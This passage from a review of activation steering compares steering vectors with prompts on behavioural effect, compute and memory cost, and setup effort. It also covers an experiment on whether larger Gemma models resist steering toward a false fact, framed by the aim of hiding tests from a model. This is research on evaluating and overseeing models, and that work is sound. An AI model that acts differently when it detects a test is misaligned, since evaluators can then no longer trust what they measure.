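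Kocielnik and colleagues report a similar ordering of these sources under prompting, so the gap between words and actions is not unique to steering. A prompt that describes a personality may also be a poor way to change behaviour. But the ordering doesn't show whether a prompt or a vector has the larger effect. A good prompt to compare with steering would give a direct instruction for the game, such as how many cards to turn over.

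The vectors made from a model's own choices are the most interesting here because they require no description of the behaviour. They affected play about seven times as much as the vectors made from instructions, but kept only 7% of their effect in the other game.

### What each method costs

Zhengxuan Wu (2025) argues in *On representation steering* that steering's low computational overhead, which papers on steering often mention, matters less than it seems because prompts also add little overhead. The model must keep a prompt's tokens in memory and attend to them each time it generates a new token. A prompt's share of this memory equals its share of the text, so a 100-token prompt takes up about 2.4% of the memory for a 4,096-token context, compared with about 0.02% for a steering vector.

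Wu estimates how much computation a 400-token prompt adds per generated token, for a model with 7 billion parameters and a context of about 16,000 tokens. He gives 0.001% in the text and 0.06% in a table, and his formula gives 0.11%. All three are probably too low, because the formula uses keys and values the size of a single attention head's. It also leaves the feed-forward networks out of the model's total computation, which overstates the prompt's share, but by less. Counting 32 heads of ordinary size and the feed-forward networks gives about 1%. A steering vector adds close to zero, but few developers would notice the difference.

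The vector saves more computation and memory when it replaces a long list of examples. By the same fuller count, 8,000 tokens of examples in a 16,000-token context would add about 20% to the computation and take up half the memory. A provider can process a fixed prompt once and reuse the result, but the model still has to attend to the prompt.

But unlike a prompt, a vector requires someone to collect or generate examples, choose a layer and a strength, and check that steering hasn't made the text worse. Stolfo and colleagues needed only 20 requests to make a vector for including a word, while a RePS vector takes 72 pairs of answers and several minutes of training. Settings rarely carry over from one model to another. Cegin and colleagues used strengths of 25 to 100 on Gemma and 1 to 4 on Llama, which often produced repetitive or empty text at the higher values. A new version of the model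 needs new vectors, while the old prompt will usually still run, though it may need revising.

A developer also needs access to the model's activations. For those who have it, Wu thinks making instructions harder to override is a better reason to steer than cost.

### Whether larger models resist steering

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) raises the possibility that steering will become less useful as models grow. The post was motivated by the problem of making a model behave as if it weren't being tested. This may be hard to do with a prompt, since telling a model that it isn't in a test might only make it suspicious. As a simpler case of making a model believe something false, the post tries to change a model's answer to a factual question.

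The question was what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in the sentence "The caracara is a(n) …". The author added it to Gemma 3 models of different sizes at increasing strengths, counted how often the answer contained "owl", and measured the damage with five easy Python problems. The smaller models answered "owl" while they could still write code. The larger ones became incoherent before they changed their answer. The trend was the same among the three smaller models on two more questions, one about Australia's capital and one about a planet.

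This is a small experiment, and readers of the post objected that it used the simplest kind of vector and very few questions. One reader suggested steering at more layers. Another reported finding no clear limit on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters with a different method, based on the structure of the model's weights. The choice of words may also have made the task harder, because a vector that favours "owl" over "hawk" does not specifically make "falcon" less likely.

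The author accepts much of this, and thinks specific false facts are probably harder to steer towards than most targets, perhaps because larger models store facts more redundantly across their layers. In support of this view, RePS vectors scored slightly higher on Gemma 3 27B than on Gemma 3 12B when the aim was to make the model mention a concept, so large models aren't resistant to steering in general.

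The author still worries that steering gets harder as models grow. Better methods may overcome this, but anyone relying on steering would have to keep finding them as models improve. The post doesn't compare steering with a prompt, and a prompt would probably have won here, since a large model can easily follow an instruction to call a caracara an owl. The prompted model would still represent the answer as false, though, and that difference matters when the goal is to hide a test from a model.
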